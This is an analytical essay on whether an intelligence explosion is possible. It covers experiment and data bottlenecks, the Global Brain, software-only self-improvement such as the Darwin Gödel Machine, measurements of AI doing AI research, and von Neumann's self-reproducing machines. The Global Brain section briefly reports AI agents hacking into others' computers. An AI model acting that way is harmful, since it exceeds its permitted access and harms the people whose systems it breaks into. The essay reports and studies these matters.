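Suppose a robot has a design fault in one of its 1,000 parts, and a week-long test reveals only whether the fault is somewhere in the group of parts tested. An engineer who tests one part at a time may need 19 years. One who tests half of the remaining parts each time needs ten weeks. With ten copies of the robot, she can find the fault in one week. She numbers the parts in binary and tests, on each copy, the parts that have a 1 in a different position, so the ten results give the faulty part's number. Thinking has made the search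 about a thousand times faster, but more thinking can't make it shorter than the week a test takes.

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that current research is far from such limits. They say laboratories complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are slow. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run out of scientists just as experiments reached their maximum speed, so more scientists would probably find faster methods. This is plausible, but it shows only that there is some room for improvement. Loosemore and Goertzel, however, conclude that a machine with a thousand times human intelligence could produce a thousand years of science in one year, provided that experiments don't become a significant limit within that range. Kelly would dispute that condition.

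Their answers to other bottlenecks are of mixed quality:

- *Investment.* Governments and companies would pay for the research once somebody had demonstrated a human-level AI, if only to keep up with each other.
- *Complicated software.* An AI that couldn't improve its program could move it to faster hardware.
- *Scarce hardware.* If the first AI needed a supercomputer, there would be few copies at first, but these could work on making hardware cheaper.
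- *Communication.* Machines could divide most research problems into parts, and signals in a computer have plenty of room to be faster than signals in a brain.

The first answer looks sound. The second depends on the reply to Kelly, because Loosemore and Goertzel say that an AI would have to set up a laboratory to develop faster hardware. They also count a rise to a thousand times human intelligence over a century as "an explosion of sorts". Slow experiments matter much less under that generous definition.

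Ord shows that slow experiments rule out growth that approaches infinity at a particular date. Such growth is possible only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, which can't happen if every round includes a week of testing. Each round could still double what the last one achieved.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a newer version of Kelly's objection, that AI would need millions of examples of every job and that collecting them would take years or decades. It concludes that the need for data would slow an explosion but not prevent it. An AI inside a data centre might design a learning method that needs far fewer examples, and Forethought gives reasons to expect that method to work elsewhere. Engineers developed the Transformer, the design behind most language models, for text, but it also handles sound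 and images. This versatility also counts against Chollet's first claim. Still, a Transformer trained only on text has very little information about sounds until somebody provides recordings, so each new field would bring at least some delay.

### The Global Brain

Heylighen proposes the Global Brain, an open network of people and technology, as an alternative to the lone self-improving machine. He compares it to a brain, in which no single cell is intelligent. For example, a mechanic in one country describes a worn gear online, a search program finds an engineer who has seen the same damage, and a factory tests her new design. The result stays on the network for the next person who has the problem. Nobody needs to understand or direct the whole process, and the network stays in contact with the world through what its members see and do.

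Chollet says that civilisation has long been improving its own intelligence, and he expects this to continue at a linear pace. Barak describes a similar process, in which people use their tools to build better tools, but he expects progress to accelerate. So seeing intelligence as a property of the network doesn't settle how quickly it will grow.

Heylighen rejects an explosion inside one isolated machine. But if the network gets better at improving itself, he has moved the explosion from the machine to the network more than he has ruled it out. There is only one Global Brain and it replaces its parts gradually, so it has no generations in the usual sense. One could still treat next year's network as the successor of this year's and apply Chalmers's argument to it. If its capacity to improve itself rose by 10% a year, it would pass a hundred times the present level in 49 years. Heylighen's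 point about closed systems doesn't rule this out, because the network isn't closed.

The remaining difference is whether the process needs people. If it does, it can't go much faster than people can read, decide and build. It would also be harder for machines to leave people behind, which was the part of Good's prediction that alarmed people most.

AI agents that use the internet fit Heylighen's description in some ways. They read what people have written, run programs that other people maintain and leave behind code that others can use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a proposal for "co-improving AI" that fits the description even better. Humans and AI systems would work together to choose research goals, design tests and experiments, and try to increase the intelligence of both. Its proponents expect this approach to produce important advances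 sooner than AI improving itself directly would, and to be easier to steer.

But sharing a network doesn't make agents part of a common mind. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, introduces an interview with the machine learning pioneer by mentioning recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. An agent that breaks into somebody's computer interacts with its surroundings but doesn't contribute to any shared thinking. Jordan treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon and calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term, so one can take the wider view of AI without expecting a Global Brain.

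The clearest test would be to imagine the same network without the people. If it would nearly stop improving, Heylighen is right that the intelligence belongs to the whole network. If the agents would carry on much as before, this is an ordinary intelligence explosion that happens to use the internet. In Ma and Narayanan's example, a human transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block bots. The agent would no longer need that human if it had a bank account and the websites let it in.

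## How far software can improve its successors without a body

If factories stopped making computer chips tomorrow, AI would probably keep improving for some time, because researchers would find better ways to use existing chips. AI systems could do this research themselves. Each system would then improve the next without anyone having to build anything, and people would only have to keep the machines running. A body ought to matter less in this software-only loop than in any other version of the intelligence explosion.

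In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson used "software" to mean everything except computing power, including training algorithms, data quality, prompts and the tools around a model. He guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress in the previous five years. He thought it might improve perhaps ten times faster once AI could do all the research, though diminishing returns and other bottlenecks might prevent this.

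The NanoGPT speedrun contest gives some idea of what software can achieve on fixed hardware. Contestants train a small language model to a set standard as fast as they can, all on the same kind of computer. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% each on average. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, but if it held throughout, the whole series took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. People did almost all of this work, with only small contributions from AI agents.

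### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program that works on its own code comes closer to the self-improvement loop. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

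Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) breeds coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which lets the model read, write and run code. The language model stays the same throughout the experiment. The surrounding program starts with only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and the agents can rewrite it. Each round goes like this:

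1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores improve an agent's chances and having many offspring reduces them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to a longer test, with up to 200 tasks for the strongest agents.
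5. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real Python projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were mundane. For example, later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring agents might never have found it.

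These gains alone don't show that the agents became better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The later agents in the full DGM therefore seem to have been better at improving agents as well as at programming, unlike Heylighen's optimising compiler.

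The agents' improvements also carried over to another language model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not practised on, about twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20%.

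Some of the reported improvement may be luck, because picking the highest of many scores on a short test favors agents that happened to do well on it. The DGM's best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7% on the full set.

A bigger limitation is that the language model never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing parent agents and deciding which agents to keep. The DGM found better ways to use the same model. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still fell short of the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues left allowing an agent to retrain its own model for future work.

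Other systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by its descendants' performance, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still classes virtually all such systems as "weak" self-improvers, which improve within a fixed framework and eventually reach diminishing returns. The DGM's comparison with a fixed improver suggests that the line between weak and strong is less sharp than that classification implies, but 80 rounds are too few to show that the gains would continue.

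### When each doubling takes less time

Whether such a loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on the two numbers in Ord's model: λ, the return to research effort, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If A is the level of the software, and research effort rises in step with A, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

The assumption about effort is that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by only 52%, because some duplicate each other's work, and the next doubling of A is 41% harder. The extra output slightly outweighs the extra difficulty, so each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4, with β unchanged, twice as many researchers produce only 32% more, and each doubling of A takes about 7% longer than the last.

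The table shows how this adds up if the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Time for a hundredfold increase | 5.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.1 years |
| Time for thirty doublings | 13 years | 30 years | 98 years |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years if nothing physical intervened. But close to the threshold, it makes surprisingly little difference to the first hundredfold increase which side the loop is on. A process that is technically fizzling out could still change a great deal before it did. (A hundredfold increase in efficiency is not the same as a hundredfold increase in intelligence, of course.)

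Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out where AI research stands. They measure A by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. As long as A grows steadily, its growth rate divided by that of research effort equals λ/β. They assume that A and research effort have both been tripling every year, which puts λ/β at 1, exactly on the threshold.

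This result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year. If research effort tripled annually in every case, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

They also drop the assumption that research effort rises in step with A, because a more capable model may not add much to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% more computing power or an equivalent improvement in software. With a ratio of 1, the loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each point increases research effort by at least 15%.

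Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per index point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

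On these figures, the loop would need to be between just under two and about seven times stronger. Naam's estimate of five to ten times overlaps with the upper end of that range. Both estimates are averages over past progress, but Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point is now worth more than it used to be. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

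*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The speed of progress alone is poor evidence of whether the number is above 1. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying chips, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

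### Running out of computing power

With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might have more ideas than they could test, because testing an idea usually means training a model, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

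The AI researchers also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This may be harmless in a growing company, but if the stock of chips were fixed, every additional AI researcher would leave fewer chips for experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. An AI that chose its experiments well might need far fewer of them, like the engineer who tested parts in groups. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies substitute researchers for computing power when the relative price of the two changes, but their results were inconclusive.

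Gundlach and colleagues found another reason for doubt. Many improvements in AI algorithms pay off mainly in very large models, so without more computing power there may be little to gain from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is the computing power available for training. Suppose T stays at 100. When A rises from 50 to 100, C doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. After that, A can rise to a million without any effect on C.

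However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have ever larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small computers, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

The loop could also stall because AI is better at some kinds of research than others. If two processes each account for half of a model's cost and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results can be tested with few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, which may require training a large model to test properly.

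METR (2026) researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say in a note on their work that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems fair, because the bottlenecks are good reasons to expect a software-only loop to level off somewhere but give little indication of where. They have little to do with whether the AI has a body, except that the obvious remedy for a shortage of chips is to make more, which people or machines would have to build.

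### What AI already does in AI research

Building a model takes both engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, such as deciding what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats the two separately, which is useful because AI is further ahead in engineering. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with human researchers' choices. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

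In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous work). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

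According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic made the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic relied on its own product to grade its own product. Even if the grades are accurate, a jump from under 1% to 26% can exaggerate the change, because gradual improvement on a task still moves it from level 3 to level 4 all at once.

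The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A company study from October 2026 shows that the two can differ widely. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half of the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the same study. OpenAI's researchers are using agents more heavily too. Willison reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's spending on them rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, but the chart doesn't measure what the researchers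 got for the money.

The most direct measurement of speed comes from METR, whose staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw unpublished results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This roughly fits Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where the company found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

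There are several reasons to treat METR's figure with caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, citing confidentiality, so readers have to take much on trust. The benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also kept adding computing power. METR doesn't think this explains the acceleration, but nobody has measured how fast the models would have improved with computing power held fixed.

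In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR has long doubted such estimates, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that well-calibrated ones are hard to get. But the polls needn't conflict with the measurement, because if AI made half of the work 12 times faster and didn't change the rest, the work as a whole would be only about 1.8 times faster. The same review warns that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it, so the absence of any work at level 5 is not very reassuring.

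An intelligence explosion would require each generation of models to speed up research further. If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast and the next generation adds nothing to that, progress will continue at a steady 1.9 times the old rate. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

AI's results are less impressive when it does research alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Trehan and Chopra studied four autonomous research attempts by language models and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Four attempts are a small sample, but the engineering results in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own system cards are mixed too. Their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but fail most complex debugging problems.

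### Borrowed experience

Nothing in the DGM's 80 rounds required a body. An agent failed some tasks, read the logs, changed its code and tried again. The language model's intelligence may well come from the experience of the embodied people whose writing it learned from, but every successor can reuse that experience with almost no extra effort. This dependence would be an obstacle only if the loop kept needing new experience from people.

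Software still needs new contributions from people to improve its successors, though many of them are hardly physical. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the limit on Anthropic's output. Reviewing code means reading it and judging whether it is good, which a completely paralysed researcher could do with the right equipment. Her judgement might depend on a lifetime of experience, but she wouldn't need to move to use it. The shortage is therefore of good judgement, which AI may or may not acquire from text and tests.

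New data are a harder case. Beren Millidge argues that most progress in AI algorithms is really progress in data. Researchers can probably gain only once from filtering bad text out of the training material, but companies also spend heavily on new material for the later stages of training. If Millidge is right, some of what looks like software improving software comes from a continuing supply of human knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could take over part of this work by designing its own training exercises. That should be easiest for programming, where a computer can check the answers, and hardest for anything that somebody has to test with real objects.

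The chips also need people to physically maintain them. If every technician left, the loop would stop once enough of the hardware had failed, however good the software was. The software needs a maintained machine, much as a mathematician needs food. This doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, but a software-only loop can't remove this dependence by improving the software.

The sceptics' predictions have had mixed success. Heylighen expected little of programs that learn from text, but they now do much of the engineering at the companies that make them. His prediction that a closed system would settle down has not really been tested, because the DGM relied on outside benchmarks and Anthropic's models rely on staff, new data and new chips. Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't handle ill-defined problems looks weaker now that a model can often choose the next research step better than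 a person, though the weaknesses that Trehan and Chopra found support it. Chollet's predictions have held up best. Code review at Anthropic is a good example of the bottlenecks he expected, although this kind of bottleneck has not prevented a considerable acceleration.

We can't infer much about physical skill from any of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to increase for the loop to run, just as Chalmers's G can increase without manual skill also increasing.

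## The argument restated for machines that build better machines

A program can get better at programming without gaining any manual skill, but a robot that makes its own successor has to design it and then build it. Good's argument covers only the design. We have to add construction to the argument to see whether it works for robots.

### Good's argument with hands

Let *making ability* be the ability to design and build robots. Good's argument then becomes:

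1. Suppose that people make a robot that has more making ability than they do.
2. People made this robot, and it can make better robots than people can. So it can make a robot with more making ability than its own.
3. The same holds for that robot, and for the one after that.
4. So, absent defeaters, making ability will rise far above the human level.

The ability to build machines replaces G, the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's formal version. The result is an *intelligence* explosion only if intelligence rises with that ability. It probably does to some extent, because designing a robot takes thought, but successive generations of robots could also get better at building for a while just by having steadier hands.

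The word "people" raises a difficulty. Good compared his machine with any one person, however clever, but no one person can make a robot from scratch. That takes miners, chip factories and firms that specialize in bearings. The robot in step 1 must therefore either outdo all of these together or buy its parts from them, as robot companies do. Buying parts makes step 1 much easier to satisfy, but then some of the ability to make robots belongs to the suppliers, and that ability won't improve just because the robot does.

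For the series to continue, each successor has to inherit the ability to build machines. A robot might build a racing car that is faster and better made than itself, but the car can't build anything. We therefore have to restrict the argument, as Chalmers allows, to robots that have hands and know how to design and assemble robots. A robot can pass on its knowledge by copying files, as a program does, but it has to build new hands for each successor.

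The gains also must not shrink too fast, which is the proportionality thesis extended to cover building as well as design. Chalmers considers a related worry, that a series of small improvements might end at a design that no further small change can improve. He thinks this unlikely because so many changes are possible, and adds that a designer can leap to a quite different design. Such a leap is harder for a robot. If it gives its successor legs instead of wheels, it has to make parts it has never made before, and much of what earlier robots learned about getting around becomes useless.

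Finally, the robots need materials, energy and tools. Chalmers admits that most feedback loops in nature peter out because some resource runs short. He expects the foreseeable energy supply to last for many generations of machines, and thinks the machines would probably also find new ways to exploit it. How long the robots' materials last depends largely on whether the robots multiply or only replace each other.

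### Copying and improving

Suppose a robot can make one new robot every six months. If every robot copies itself, there will be about 560 trillion of them after 49 rounds, and none will be any better than the first. If each robot instead makes one successor that is 10% better and then retires, 49 rounds will produce 49 new robots, and the last will be over a hundred times better at making robots than the first. The copying robots would run out of materials long before the last round, while the improving robots would use hardly any, even if every success took a thousand failed prototypes.

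Copying can still help improve the machines. Ray Solomonoff, the AI researcher who set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, also discussed what Chalmers calls a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. A thousand robots can test a thousand designs at once, but copying the robots doesn't produce the designs.

*From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes an early demonstration by Nils Aall Barricelli, who taught physics in Oslo. He filled a row of squares on graph paper with numbers. In each round, every number copied itself into another square, so a 3, for example, also appeared three places to the right. If two numbers landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers spread and settled into a stable pattern, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything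 more complex than plain numbers".

Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. In 1953 he ran this version on a computer in Princeton, and groups of numbers appeared that reproduced together and repaired damage. Later he made the groups play a simple board game whenever they competed for a square. In several runs from 1960, a growing share of the groups played with at least some skill. Other runs showed no such trend, and in one a parasite evolved and stopped the improvement. So copying with random variation can produce improvement, but not reliably, and in this case Barricelli had to change the rules twice from outside the system.

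### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Barricelli's numbers could copy themselves from the start. The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could copy itself if none of its parts could. He lectured on the problem in the late 1940s, and the lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

He imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. A version from 1948 has eight kinds of parts. Four process signals, and the others are a girder, a muscle that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine catches parts that bump into it and tests them to identify them. For example, a part that contracts when stimulated is a muscle.

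The machine itself has four components:

- The *constructor*, A, builds any machine from a description of it.
- The *copier*, B, makes copies of any description.
- The *controller*, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The *description* of a machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of girders. A girder sticking out to the side stands for a one, and a gap stands for a zero.

To reproduce, the machine goes through these steps:

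1. The controller starts the copier, which makes copies of the description.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which builds the new machine and uses up one copy of the description in the process.
3. The controller attaches another copy to the new machine and cuts it loose.

If the description is φ(A + B + C), the result is another A + B + C with its own description. If the parent makes one extra copy of the description, it can keep that copy and reproduce again.

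Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a recipe without following it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would need to include another, and so on forever. The machine also doesn't have to examine itself, which von Neumann thought would probably lead to logical paradoxes.

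Von Neumann then went beyond copying by adding a unit, D, which can be any machine. Given the description φ(A + B + C + D), A + B + C will build A + B + C + D, a machine more complicated than itself. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* points out that he credited this to the copier, because it can copy the description of any machine, no matter how complicated.

However, the description of D has to come from somewhere. Von Neumann considered random change as one source. A random change to the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile, but if the change affects only the description of D, the offspring can still reproduce and will pass it on. He also mentioned that a machine could rewrite its own description based on experience, but said this would need much more analysis.

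Von Neumann therefore explained the building and left the design mostly open, while Good did the reverse. To combine their ideas, let D be Good's designing machine. It works out a better designer, D′, and writes the description φ(A + B + C + D′). The constructor then builds the new machine from this description, and the copier gives the new machine a copy of it. The designer improves in every generation, although A, B and C stay the same. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that evolution can similarly produce more complex organisms without redesigning the basic biochemical machinery, because it only has to change and extend the genetic instructions.

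The constructor can build anything that consists of parts from the container, but it can't make a new *kind* of part. Engineers who want a better robot often need a new kind of part, such as a lighter motor or a more sensitive skin. Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown away half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half". He also put off the question of energy, and his design includes no way for a machine to repair itself.

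The version von Neumann worked out in most detail replaces the floating parts with an endless grid of squares, each of which can be in 29 different states. The machine and its description would fill about 200,000 squares, too many for any computer of the time. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which Pesavento and a collaborator completed in 1994 after extending the rules slightly. The grid makes reproduction easier because empty squares are freely available. But machines on the grid can't easily move, so a parent that used the same building site twice would wreck its first child. Von Neumann planned to give each machine a rule for choosing new sites that would keep all its descendants apart.

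### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann designed this machine partly to resolve a conflict between two claims that both seem obvious. The first is that machines seem able to make only simpler machines, because a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it as well as the means to build it. A machine tool, for example, is more complicated than the things it makes. The second is that living things make others as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become far more complicated as they evolved.

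Von Neumann answered that each claim is true on one side of a threshold of complexity. Below it, a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A factory might make lathes that make screws, and the screws make nothing. Above it, a machine can make others at least as complicated as itself. In 1949, sixteen years before Good's best-known paper, von Neumann said that this process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, the threshold would be in the millions of parts.

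*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* turns this idea into a theorem. It assigns every system a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. A system avoids this decline if and only if its rank reaches a certain threshold.

A machine above the threshold can make one as good as itself, so a line of such machines needn't get worse. An intelligence explosion also requires each machine to exceed its maker by some minimum ratio. Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee that improvement, since bacteria have been above it for billions of years and most of their descendants are still bacteria.

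Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult the things a machine can do are, rather than how intricate the machine is, and this also isn't quite intelligence. He was willing to count parts as a crude measure, but by that measure adding a useless third arm to a robot is an advance. He asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, but said nobody could answer properly until someone defined "efficiency".

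The threshold may still help the argument at its starting point. Chalmers notes that the loop could in principle begin well below human intelligence, with any system that can improve itself or design a better one. He isn't sure such systems exist, although he thinks evolution might count as an indirect example. A fairly stupid robot that could reproduce and improve might therefore be enough to start the process, but if evolution is a guide, the process could take a very long time.

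### Trying the argument on cases

Suppose first that a robot spoils 20 of every 100 gearboxes, ten because it plans badly and ten because its fingers slip. If it rewrites its control program and changes nothing else, perfect planning would still leave ten spoiled. A better mind in the same body therefore seems to reach a limit soon.

But a better mind can work around the fingers. It might design a successor with larger screws, or use its stiff fingers to make a finer gripper. People are the best evidence for this. Human hands have changed very little in the history of our species, yet we now make chips with parts far too small for any finger to place, because we used our hands to make tools and those tools to make finer ones. So keeping the same body doesn't stop the loop if the body is good enough to make tools, though every generation has to spend time making them.

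Now suppose the robot builds a successor with finer hands but gives it the old program. The successor can assemble parts that its maker would have dropped. But if people designed the finer hands, the old program can't design even finer ones, so progress stops when the people's plans run out.

By following a fixed procedure, a maker can sometimes exceed the precision of its own tools without becoming any smarter. Toolmakers can produce very flat metal plates by grinding three rough ones against each other in alternating pairs. Two plates can fit each other if they curve in opposite ways, but three can all fit each other only if they are flat. The finished plates are flatter than anything the toolmaker started with. But the gains soon level off, and the method improves only flatness.

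These two cases suggest that mind and body have to improve together. Chalmers allows for this, saying that G needn't amplify itself alone as long as G and H are "jointly self-amplifying", meaning that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. For example, a better mind designs better hands, and the hands build a better computer for the next mind. This is probably the most realistic form of the embodied argument, but also a more demanding one, since a problem with either the mind or the body can hold up the other.

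Human reproduction is an embodied loop that has run for as long as people have existed, yet it hasn't led to an intelligence explosion. Two of the three requirements hold, since children inherit the ability to have children and materials are plentiful. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Reproduction is his example of a method that is not obviously extendible, because having better sex doesn't produce exceptionally intelligent children.

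Only the requirement about gains fails. Very intelligent parents have no more control than other parents over how their child's brain develops, and their children are on average less exceptional than they are. In von Neumann's terms, parents have a constructor and a copier, but they can't edit the description. The superteacher had a similar problem, since a teacher can't redesign a pupil's brain.

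Chalmers mentions that genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible. Pearce (2012) develops this idea at length in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He calls people "recursively self-improving organic robots" and describes two ways they might rewrite their genes.

In the slower way, parents choose or edit their children's genes, and the children grow up to do the same for their own children with greater skill. Pearce expects the gains to build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, and he says this would not be a "Biosingularity". If each generation takes 25 years and improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 1,225 years.

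The faster way is for adults to edit their own genes. They would use "narrow" AI, which is good only at particular tasks, to simulate each change beforehand. An edit that improved their thinking would help them choose the next one, and nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Pearce expects this to produce exponential growth.

Pearce acknowledges the obstacles. Proper trials in people would take decades, and they would be hard to interpret because everyone except identical twins has different genes. Researchers improved learning in mice by giving them extra copies of a gene, but the mice also became more sensitive to pain. A second edit might fix that, but it could have side effects too, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. Pearce expects enthusiasts to go ahead without waiting for ethics committees.

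Skipping the committees would reduce paperwork but wouldn't produce evidence any faster, because it takes twenty years to learn whether an edit is still safe after twenty years. Many of the genes that shape the brain also do so before birth or in childhood, so changing them in an adult might achieve little. Pearce's proposal could therefore make human reproduction extendible without making it fast. Good simulations could replace some of the waiting, but then the AI would be doing much of the work, and improving itself might be easier than improving us.

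### How building time changes the speed

The embodied argument also differs from the speed explosion in how it treats time. In the example where infinitely many generations fit into four years, only design takes time. The first generation takes two years to design, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

Chalmers introduces the speed explosion by imagining AI systems that design new processors. Those processors also have to be manufactured, and designing one in a week instead of a year doesn't shorten the time a factory needs to make it. So even without robots, the speed explosion depends on manufacturing, but the calculation includes no time for it.

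Suppose that every generation takes another six months to build and test. The time needed for n generations, in years, is then

4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2

Total design time never exceeds four years, but building time keeps adding up without limit. Twenty generations take about 14 years, and if each is 10% better than the last, capability rises about 6.7-fold. The twenty-first machine would take about a minute to design and six months to build. From then on there are two generations a year, so capability grows by 1.1² − 1, or 21%, a year and doubles roughly every three years and eight months.

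Capability therefore keeps growing and will eventually pass any given level, but it no longer becomes infinite by a particular date. If every generation takes at least six months, there can be at most twenty in ten years, however fast the machines think.

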